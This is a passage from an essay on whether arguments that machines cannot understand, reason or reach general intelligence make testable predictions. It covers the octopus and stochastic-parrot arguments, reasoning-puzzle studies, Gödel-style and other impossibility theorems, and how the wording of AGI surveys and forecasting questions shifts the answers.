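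Bender and Koller could not easily deny that GPT-3 was a pure language model, because they used GPT-2 to illustrate the limits of such models and GPT-3 had the same kind of training. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models that had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, and they got between 98.5% and 100% of additions right. Bender and Koller's appendix treats arithmetic as an external world that a system has to connect with language, so this success should count as some evidence of understanding, even though someone might object that sums are only patterns among symbols and require no meaning.

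People still argue about the other cases. A modern chatbot will readily discuss a coconut catapult, but its developers have also trained it on human ratings, and often on images. Bender and Koller exempted such training in advance, accepting that text combined with other information could teach some meaning. The exemption is fair, but it means their strict claim covers few of the systems people now use. The bear example is a poor test because they never said what a good answer would be, and the usual advice depends on the kind of bear. Hikers are told to fight back against an attacking black bear but generally to play dead with a grizzly.

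### How much can text reveal?

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) interprets Bender and Koller as claiming that systems limited to form lack understanding by definition. This interpretation is almost right. They define meaning as a link to something outside the text, but that definition alone doesn't imply that nobody could work out the link from the text.

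Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who had to explain the lights they saw moving in the sky. Many theories fitted what they saw, and a preference for simple ones helped them choose. The octopus might similarly notice that some words appear in step with the tides, then use those words to work out others. Guerzhoy also thinks the success of language models at addition shows how poorly we understand what can be learned from observation alone.

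Some evidence suggests that text reveals a good deal about the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that the numerical codes language models learn for words can be mapped onto the codes vision models learn for pictures, closely enough to find the right picture from a word. The two kinds of model seem to arrange their codes similarly, with "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "spoon" in both. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses whether such a match could make a model's internal states be *about* dogs. That question is philosophical, but whether the match is good enough to identify pictures can be tested, and the answer bears directly on the prediction that the octopus could never pick out a coconut.

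Bender and Koller named one result that would seem to contradict their conclusion. Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If these became as accurate as systems trained on translations, meaning might be learnable from form. But they immediately offered another interpretation, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Given that alternative, the result could not refute the claim that meaning can't be learned from form. It could only change what people thought translation required, as Deep Blue changed what Hofstadter thought chess required.

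Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the core argument under some definitions of meaning but says it implies nothing about how models will perform on tasks carried out entirely in text. A translation program could use a rich internal model of the world for every sentence and still work without meaning in the required sense, if it had built that model from text alone. Bowman found researchers citing the argument as though it showed a defect in particular models. One paper used it to justify a new training technique, although the models would still learn only from text. If the argument is right, no such technique could give the models meaning, even if it improved their answers.

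### Parrots and next words

In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the debate its most famous phrase, "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is mostly about the social and environmental costs of large language models, describes such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without any reference to meaning.

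"Without any reference to meaning" can be read as the definitional claim again, which no output can refute. "Stitching together" suggests an empirical claim, that models depend on which words tend to appear near each other and will fail when those patterns favour a wrong answer. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this claim in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages with unusual rules to GPT-4o and three other models, gave no examples of the languages in use, and asked for text that followed the rules. Relying on familiar word patterns would often have led to a wrong answer.

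The models made mistakes, but their outputs changed in the direction the instructions required, and a few exactly matched the answer key for a hard translation. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it. These results refute the claim that surface patterns explain everything models write. Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim to have shown humanlike understanding, and they point out that almost everything in their experiment counts as pattern matching if a "pattern" can be as abstract as you like. A critic who uses the word that broadly is no longer predicting that models will fail.

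The claim that a model "only predicts the next word" works in much the same way. It roughly describes how most language models start their training and produce their output, but "only" misleadingly suggests that predicting words must be easy. To predict what follows "417 plus 268 equals", a model has to add, unless it has seen the sum before.

The phrase may also mean that a model never prepares for anything beyond the next word, which can be tested. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model activated its internal code for "rabbit", a possible rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that code, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The model still produced one word at a time, but it had prepared the line's last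 word in advance.

### Whether language models reason

The most popular claim of this kind today is that language models do not really reason, and some of its defenders state it quite precisely. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) notes that dictionaries and psychologists define reasoning as something like thinking about a matter logically and systematically. He argues that nothing in a language model enforces logic. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text given the text so far, which makes it a *Markov kernel* in mathematical terms. In his view, when its output looks logical, it is reproducing regularities in its training data.

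The mathematical description is correct, but it excludes very little. Any program that reads a limited amount of text and prints one symbol at a time fits it, including one that checks every step of a proof. The kernel is also not a stored list of answers. With 100,000 possible pieces of text and room for 100,000 of them in a row, the list would need about 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ entries, far more than Block's table. The model has to compute its probabilities, and we can't tell from the description whether that computation deserves to be called reasoning.

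Højer also proposes two measurements that could replace the word. One asks how much a model's probabilities change when a question is reworded without altering its logic. Suppose that a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 and the only wrong one 0.03, and that changing the names in the question makes this 0.90 and 0.10. The standard measure of the difference is

½ × (|0.97 − 0.90| + |0.03 − 0.10|) = 0.07

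and a perfectly steady model would score 0. The other measurement asks how much probability the model gives to a conclusion that follows by a rule of logic. If it is told that the match is off when it rains, and that it is raining, it should be nearly certain that the match is off.

Both are good operational definitions that a sceptic could use to predict failures. But Højer writes that good scores would only illustrate the stability of the kernel, so they would not persuade him that a model reasons. He would rather call what it does "inference". His claim that models do not reason is therefore a definitional limit, so only the measurements are worth forecasting.

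Applying the standard to people causes trouble. Højer takes steadiness under rewording from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people lack it. In one of their experiments, people's choice between the same two health programmes changed depending on whether the programmes were described in terms of lives saved or deaths. Most of us would say that those people could reason but did it badly.

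Models can be unsteady too. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, yet some models subtracted the five. Remarks like this cut the accuracy of some models by up to 65%.

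### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 several of the same researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles whose difficulty can be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023.

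The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles but clearly better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. One model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only a handful in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution.

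Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a philanthropic foundation, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. His main objections were:

- Writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi can use up the text a model is allowed to produce, and some models said they were stopping for that reason.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the crossing is impossible, and the models lost marks for not managing it.
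- When he asked instead for a short program that would print the solution, models could handle 15 disks.

Lawsen wrote the reply partly as a joke, listing an AI model as co-author, and later said that it contained mistakes, but its objection about impossible puzzles was sound. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by a Spanish-led team, repeated the tests with only solvable crossings, and models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could work in stages, so the limit on text did not fully explain their failures.

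A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability, either. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and that one wrong move spoils the solution. Its chance of finishing is 0.999 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The calculation is incomplete because real mistakes are not independent and it doesn't explain why the models wrote less. But it shows how misleading it is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because its solutions break down at a certain length, when few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

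In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a small, ordinary language model for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. It also told the model how to choose each move, so the result showed reliable execution, not discovery. Anyone who had forecast that systems built on language models would never get past a dozen disks was proved wrong after five months. Someone who thinks that such systems don't *really* reason can accept the result without changing their mind.

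### Tests of understanding

To find out whether a pupil understands something, a teacher usually asks the pupil to explain it, apply it and work through an example that wasn't in the book, rather than starting with the nature of mind. Researchers have turned each of these tasks into a test for machines.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they explain. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. A person who could give that explanation would rarely make that mistake, so exams can test people's understanding with only a few questions. The same exams may mislead when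 a model takes them.

The study covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Models defined them correctly about 94% of the time. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as guessing, their error scores were 0.55 for recognizing examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them. This gap between defining concepts and using them is a real weakness in those models, and the test makes it easy to forecast whether it will last.

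Testing transfer requires material that a model cannot have seen before, such as the invented languages used by Zimmerman and colleagues or the coloured grids in ARC. In 2020 the GPT-3 researchers used made-up words. They told the model that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence using the word. The model wrote that two people "screeghed at each other for several minutes" before going out for ice cream. The sentence is grammatical despite the odd spelling, and it clearly treats screeging as something people do to each other, although the trip for ice cream fits poorly with a sword fight.

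Researchers can also look inside a model, which partly answers Block's worry that behaviour alone won't reveal a table of stored replies. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz describe three levels to look for:

1. *Conceptual understanding*: the model has an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing, such as a bridge's name and a description of it.
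2. *Understanding of the state of the world*: it connects such features into facts and keeps track as they change.
3. *Principled understanding*: it stops relying on many separate facts and uses a compact procedure that produces them.

A well-known example of the second level involves the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves, then found that they could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered this internal board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Although the network was trained only on form, it had developed something that worked like a model of the game. *Modular Arithmetic* found an example nearer the third level, in which language models have separate pathways for the different digits of a sum.

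Beckmann and Queloz add that models often run several mechanisms side by side, so a compact procedure may compete with shallow shortcuts. That would explain how the same model can state a rule and then break it. It also makes "does it understand, yes or no?" a poor question, for much the same reason that Papert disliked "can computers play chess?" Searle would not accept any of these mechanisms as understanding, since they are all formal.

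It is partly unclear how much newer models have changed the results. The arithmetic results changed within months, and the river-crossing failures largely disappeared once the puzzles were solvable. It is less clear whether Potemkin understanding has declined. In a related check, the reasoning model o3-mini agreed with its own earlier answers far more often than GPT-4o did, but a model can consistently apply the wrong idea. All the models in that study date from early 2025 or before, so its scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

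Delays like this are common. Bowman looked at ten papers, all from one 2021 conference, that analysed the weaknesses of language models, and none of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019. On one test of common sense, the older model that half of the papers relied on did slightly worse than chance, while a newer one of similar design scored 96%. A forecaster who reads about a failure should check which model failed before drawing conclusions about machines in general.

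### Trust, moral status and Putnam's decision

A claim can matter even if it doesn't help predict performance. If you ask a friend for advice, you may want someone who means what she says and will answer for it, and a low error rate doesn't replace that. Someone who thinks that machines can't mean anything has a reason not to trust a machine in that way, however good its advice is. But a hospital that wants to know how often a program misreads scans needs the error rate, which can't be inferred from the claim that the program doesn't understand medicine. Bowman warns that this kind of argument can backfire. If researchers tell the people running a harmful system that it doesn't understand language, and those people can see that it works for their purposes, they may stop listening before the researchers get to the harm.

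Moral status is a clearer case. Whether a machine is conscious could greatly affect how we ought to treat it, even if the answer changed no forecast of what it will do.

In his 1964 paper *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a robot whose psychology matched a person's, down to its reports of what it felt and saw. He argued that even if we knew everything about its behaviour and construction, we would still have to decide whether to call it conscious, because there would be nothing left to discover. The decision was whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. Putnam preferred to include them, since he thought discriminating between hard and soft bodies was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

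Searle disagreed. He insisted that the difference between things with minds and things without them must be intrinsic and cannot be "just in the eye of the beholder", because otherwise people could treat hurricanes as having minds if they liked. On his view, there is a fact about the robot that we, including forecasters, might get wrong. But if Putnam is right, anyone who forecasts the year in which machines become conscious is forecasting what people will decide to say about them, much as Turing did when he predicted how people would use the word "thinking" by 2000.

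## Impossibility theorems and what they forbid in practice

People who reject Searle's conclusion can define "understand" differently, but they can't reject a theorem that way, because its terms have exact definitions and anyone can check the proof. Formal limits all have the form "any system that meets definitions A and B lacks property C". The proof makes this certain, but it doesn't establish whether a particular machine meets A and B, or whether the machine needs C to do its job.

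By the halting theorem, a computer program that checks whether programs eventually stop, and is never wrong, cannot give an answer for every program. A company can still use such a checker on its payroll software, because it needs answers only about that software. If the checker can't decide about one version, the company can write a simpler version.

### No free lunch

Some theorems sound sweeping because definition A covers far more cases than anyone will ever encounter. Suppose a program sees three binary digits and must guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits. Any rule, such as always repeating the third digit or always guessing its opposite, is right for exactly 8 of them, because each of the eight possible beginnings has two endings and a rule can be right about only one.

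The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, extend this idea to methods of searching for solutions. No method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Edmonds based his argument against a universal intelligence on these theorems.

But Edmonds's result rules out very little in practice, because the average gives every possible sequence equal weight, including those in which the past is no guide to the future. In the real world, someone who guesses that the sun will rise tomorrow does much better than someone who guesses that it won't.

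### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

J. R. Lucas made the best-known attempt to derive a limit on machines from a theorem. He started from a result that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about *formal systems*, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system that can do basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement that amounts to "this system does not prove this statement". If the system proved the statement, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove it, so the statement is true.

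Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to minds:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are those that some formal system proves.
2. If the machine is consistent, there is a Gödel statement that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person can see that this statement is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas thought engineers would one day be able to make a machine reproduce any single piece of mind-like behaviour, often better than a person. He denied only that one machine could reproduce all such behaviour, just as for any number there is a greater one but no number is greater than all the others. He admitted that the question the machine cannot answer is niggling, even trivial. An engineer can add the statement the machine cannot prove to its axioms, but that makes a new machine with an unprovable statement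 of its own.

Critics have mostly attacked the third step. Gödel's proof shows that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes a related objection by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, that people may be machines whose program is too complicated for them ever to write down its Gödel statement. Lucas answered that he could get help from other mathematicians and from computers.

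Armstrong and colleagues found that the argument tacitly assumes a real program on a real computer resembles a perfect reasoner more than it resembles a person. The perfect reasoner is consistent and instantly knows everything that follows from its axioms. A language model contradicts itself, and it can print a Gödel statement and label it true as easily as any other sentence. Lucas held that human contradictions are mistakes rather than policy, and that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. But his reply requires showing that a consistent system lies behind the mistakes, in both the machine and the person.

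Lucas also imagined a machine so complex that it got the Gödel question right. He wrote that it would not be "a machine within the meaning of the act". This turned a formal limit into a definitional one, because any machine that succeeds no longer counts as one.

His argument therefore gives a forecaster no reason to bet against a machine at any particular task. It leaves only the weaker prediction that Armstrong and colleagues drew from it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. That prediction is too vague to test, but a recent theorem describes one such problem exactly.

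### Accurate, trusted and human-level

In a 2026 conference paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. The result depends on how the paper defines those properties. In the paper, a system receives a problem and returns either an answer or "don't know".

| Term | Definition |
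|---|---|
| Accurate | It never gives a wrong answer to any problem, though it may say "don't know" |
| Trusted | Some group of people assumes that it is accurate |
| Human-level | It has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution |

The proof uses a program, G, that asks the AI system whether G always halts. If the system answers yes, G runs forever. If it gives any other answer, G stops at once. In the simplest case, where the system always replies and always gives the same reply, the proof goes like this:

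1. If the system answered yes, G would run forever, and the answer would be wrong.
2. An accurate system therefore doesn't answer yes.
3. So G stops, which means that it always halts.
4. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can follow these steps and so prove that G halts.
5. The system itself can never say so, which means it is not human-level.

People who doubted the system's accuracy could not get past the second step of the proof. A different AI system that assumed the first one was accurate could give the same proof, so the theorem does not show that people have a power that machines lack. Retraining the system to handle G helps only until someone writes a new G that consults the retrained system. Lucas made the same argument against improved machines.

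Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through a network and checking whether a program will ever do something harmful. They also relax the demand for perfect accuracy, so that when the system outputs "halts" with probability *p*, the true probability need only be within 0.25 of *p*. If the system meets this condition for every program and always finishes, some program still provably halts at least 99% of the time, yet the system always outputs "don't know" for it.

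The main theorem applies to a deployed system only if the system is never wrong about any program, including programs that nobody will ever write, and its users assume that it is never wrong, rather than just finding it reliable. Current language models fail the first condition many times a day. Even if a system met both conditions, the failure would matter only if somebody needed an answer about a program that runs the system and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the system evaluating them may become plausible as AI grows more general.

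The definition of human-level is also strict enough that a chess program could beat every living player and still not meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan write that a system that struggled with positions most players can solve would arguably not be human-level. They add that many advanced chess programs still struggle with some positions that experts find easy.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) had already published the same core theorem in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, with "safe" where they now write "accurate" and "AGI" where they now write "human-level reasoning". In that paper, "safe" meant only that the system made no false claims. A system could meet that definition while giving a burglar correct instructions, and fail it by getting one harmless question wrong. Someone who read only the title could easily conclude that mathematicians had proved safe AGI impossible.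 The new terms are better because they are less likely to mislead readers in this way, though the proof is equally sound under both.

### Can a computer model a mind?

Some arguments have the air of a theorem without a proof. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their argument is roughly this:

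1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running a mathematical model of it.
2. The human mind is a complex system, which keeps changing and depends on its surroundings.
3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer will match human intelligence.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) support the third step by saying that complex systems are not *ergodic*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with both outcomes equally likely. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, and almost everyone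 who keeps playing ends up with next to nothing.

They argue that human behaviour is like this, so the data a program learns from will never properly represent the situations it meets later, and good results on the old data don't guarantee good results on the new. That may be so, but a program can succeed without such a guarantee. People also have to apply what they learned in the past to different situations.

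Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to the first edition. He notes that "cannot" might mean that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems (the *epistemic* sense) or that no such method could ever exist (the *logical* sense). The book's argument requires the logical sense, and the book compares its conclusion to the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but Rapaport finds no such proof in it. On the possibility of new kinds of mathematics, it cites eminent physicists who thought the necessary revolution impossible. He also notes that the book defines complex systems almost as systems that nobody can model well enough to predict, which would make the third step of the argument true by definition and leave the second in doubt.

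Rapaport's other objection is that AGI doesn't require a perfect copy of a brain. Human abilities cover a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within that range. People themselves act on partial and often mistaken models of the world. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

They deny demanding perfection, and say that mathematics cannot capture even how a foraging parrot copes with a new situation. In the 2026 paper they also say that their claim is about whether anyone can obtain the models, not whether a computer could run them. Simulating a brain from physics, for example, would require the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. This clarifies their position, but it also makes the limit empirical, because no theorem settles whether future research will find good enough models.

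An earlier version of the argument, Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), was easier to test. It held that no program could emulate human dialogue because no mathematical model of dialogue was possible. Six years later, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in most of their five-minute conversations. Landgrebe and Smith can call that partial emulation, but if they would say the same of any success, their claim no longer rules out any result.

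They are also unmoved by benchmark scores, and their reasons are partly good. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed on a well-known programming test. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems, and models could also reproduce some of the test's solutions from memory. But leaked answers cannot explain a proof that nobody had found before, so AI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems are harder to dismiss. Still, mathematics has explicit rules, and the argument is mainly about open-ended situations that lack them. For example, Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply. Either claim would make a good forecast if it came with a deadline and someone to judge the outcome.

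### Missing information

Another argument for permanent limits is that even if the right model exists, the facts it needs will be missing. Liberties' *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever* opens with the example of a coin flip. Someone who knew everything relevant could predict how the coin would land, but nobody has that information beforehand. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) applies the same reasoning to elections and fame. He argues that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because too many factors were involved and so much depended on how people influenced one another.

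The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) summarizes Sunstein's evidence, which includes a contest where 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The teams had years of data, but their models did only slightly better than chance. This is also an empirical limit, despite the "not ever" in the title of Sunstein's essay. Better data could refute it for a particular question, and Sunstein allows that AI may forecast some things more accurately than people do.

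### Three questions for any such theorem

A forecaster who comes across a new impossibility result can ask:

1. Does it also bind people?
2. How often does the forbidden case occur?
3. Would an approximate solution be enough?

A limit that also applies to people can't show that machines will do worse than people. A person guessing the fourth binary digit also gets 8 out of 16, and Sunstein says that no human being could have foreseen Swift's career either. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made this argument against Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he doesn't, it is true and everyone else can say so.

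Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, examines an argument that people are exempt from these limits. According to the argument, brains are not computers because people cope with complex systems that no computer can adequately model. But this assumes that a computer could cope only by having an adequate model, and if people manage without one, perhaps machines can too.

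How often the forbidden case occurs depends on who writes the programs. Ordinary programmers have no reason to write anything like G, so a checker might run for decades without being given one. An attacker who wants to get past the checker may write such a program on purpose. Even then, "don't know" is a safe answer if the owner refuses to run any program the checker hasn't cleared, though the owner will sometimes turn away a harmless program.

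Approximate solutions are often enough. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that comes from mathematical proof, and say that nobody can provide it. Rapaport replies that people don't drive perfectly either, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that a machine can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. Farmers and pilots rely on weather forecasts every day, so the comparison suggests that a partial emulation can be useful.

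An approximation can be too loose to be useful. Sunstein thinks AI may be able to give accurate probability ranges for events in complex systems, but that for some questions the ranges will never narrow much. If a program estimates that two strangers have between a 5% and a 95% chance of falling in love, it may well be right, but the range is so wide that they will learn more by meeting.

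## How definitions change AI surveys and forecasts

Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 70% chance that, by 2030, some AI system will do every kind of desk work as well as a competent professional. A researcher asks each of them how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) is by that date. Ana would call such a system AGI, so she answers 70%. Ben thinks AGI also requires genuine understanding, and he says no test could show that a machine has it, so he answers 0%. The researcher reports an average of 35%.

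The 35% averages a forecast with a definitional limit, so it doesn't describe either person's belief about any event. Anyone who reads it will think that the two forecasters consider such a system unlikely, when both consider it likely.

The average can also mislead people about trends. Among 100 respondents split evenly between Ana's view and Ben's, the average is 35%. If 25 of Ben's supporters drop the extra requirement, it rises to 52.5%, although nobody has changed their mind about what AI will do. If instead all 100 become 90% sure of the achievement, it rises only to 45%. Reporting the median, or middle answer, doesn't solve this. With 51 people on Ben's side, the median is 0%, and if two of them join Ana, it jumps to 70%.

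The researcher could have avoided this by describing the achievement, asking how likely it is, and separately asking whether the respondent would call it AGI.

Few real respondents are as strict as Ben, but they can choose from many definitions of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, lists eight. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Other definitions require a system to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, or to automate nearly all AI research. "Transformative AI" requires the largest effects, a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

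Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: a system with a given ability exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes society. The gaps between these events can be long. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, although software can spread much faster. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

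### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts found a striking effect of wording in its surveys of AI researchers. The first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents. For the third, in autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues. They put the question of when machines would outperform people at everything in two ways:

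- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- *Full automation of labor* arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both versions included instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each outcome a 50% chance.

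| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it about 70 years later.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some may have considered physical work only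 when they thought about occupations, or may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to. A future survey could test these explanations by giving both questions the same introduction.

The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and others gave its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 50 years. Under the same definition of HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

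People who report these surveys also mix up the definitions. When Sarma and colleagues describe the 70-year gap, they define HLMI as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is the much weaker definition used in an older survey by other researchers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, changes "better *and* more cheaply" to "better *or* more cheaply", so a machine that did every task worse than people but more cheaply would qualify.

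Forecasts of particular tasks have been much easier to check. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could arguably do so in 2023. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, about three years after the survey.

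However, experts can disagree even when a question is clear. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. They disagreed about what AI would do, and surveys should reveal that kind of disagreement.

### Predicting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can:

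- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it
- do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour

The question was whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and a median year of 2050 if it did happen. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

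According to the article's heading, experts expect AGI "by 2050", but this omits the condition on their forecast. Someone whose answers match all the experts' medians would give a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The chance would reach 50% around 2057.

Asking about a vote guarantees a decision, but it makes the forecast partly about the voters. Ana could be certain that a qualifying system will exist in 2040 and still expect the panel to vote no, because she thinks many of its members share Ben's view. The definition given to the voters also needs care, because a footnote to the same article describes AGI as exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

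The institute had already misreported the answers to a similar question. It asked experts what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. But someone who is sure that exactly 23% of panelists will choose the scenario might consider the scenario itself very unlikely. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

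The expert median of 2050 is slightly later than the 2047 that Grace and colleagues found in 2023, but this doesn't show that experts have become more cautious, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. The new question leaves out physical work and allows higher costs, which makes the target easier, but it also requires a product on the market and the agreement of a panel. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, another group gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task. The twenty-year difference could come from the definition, the people or both, and nobody can tell which until one group answers both questions.

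### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

A forecasting platform has to define its terms, because it eventually has to score the forecasts. Metaculus asked when the first "weakly general" AI system would be devised, tested and publicly announced. To count, a single system must be able to:

- pass the kind of Turing test once used to award the Loebner Prize's silver medal, and do so reliably
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to see what a pronoun refers to
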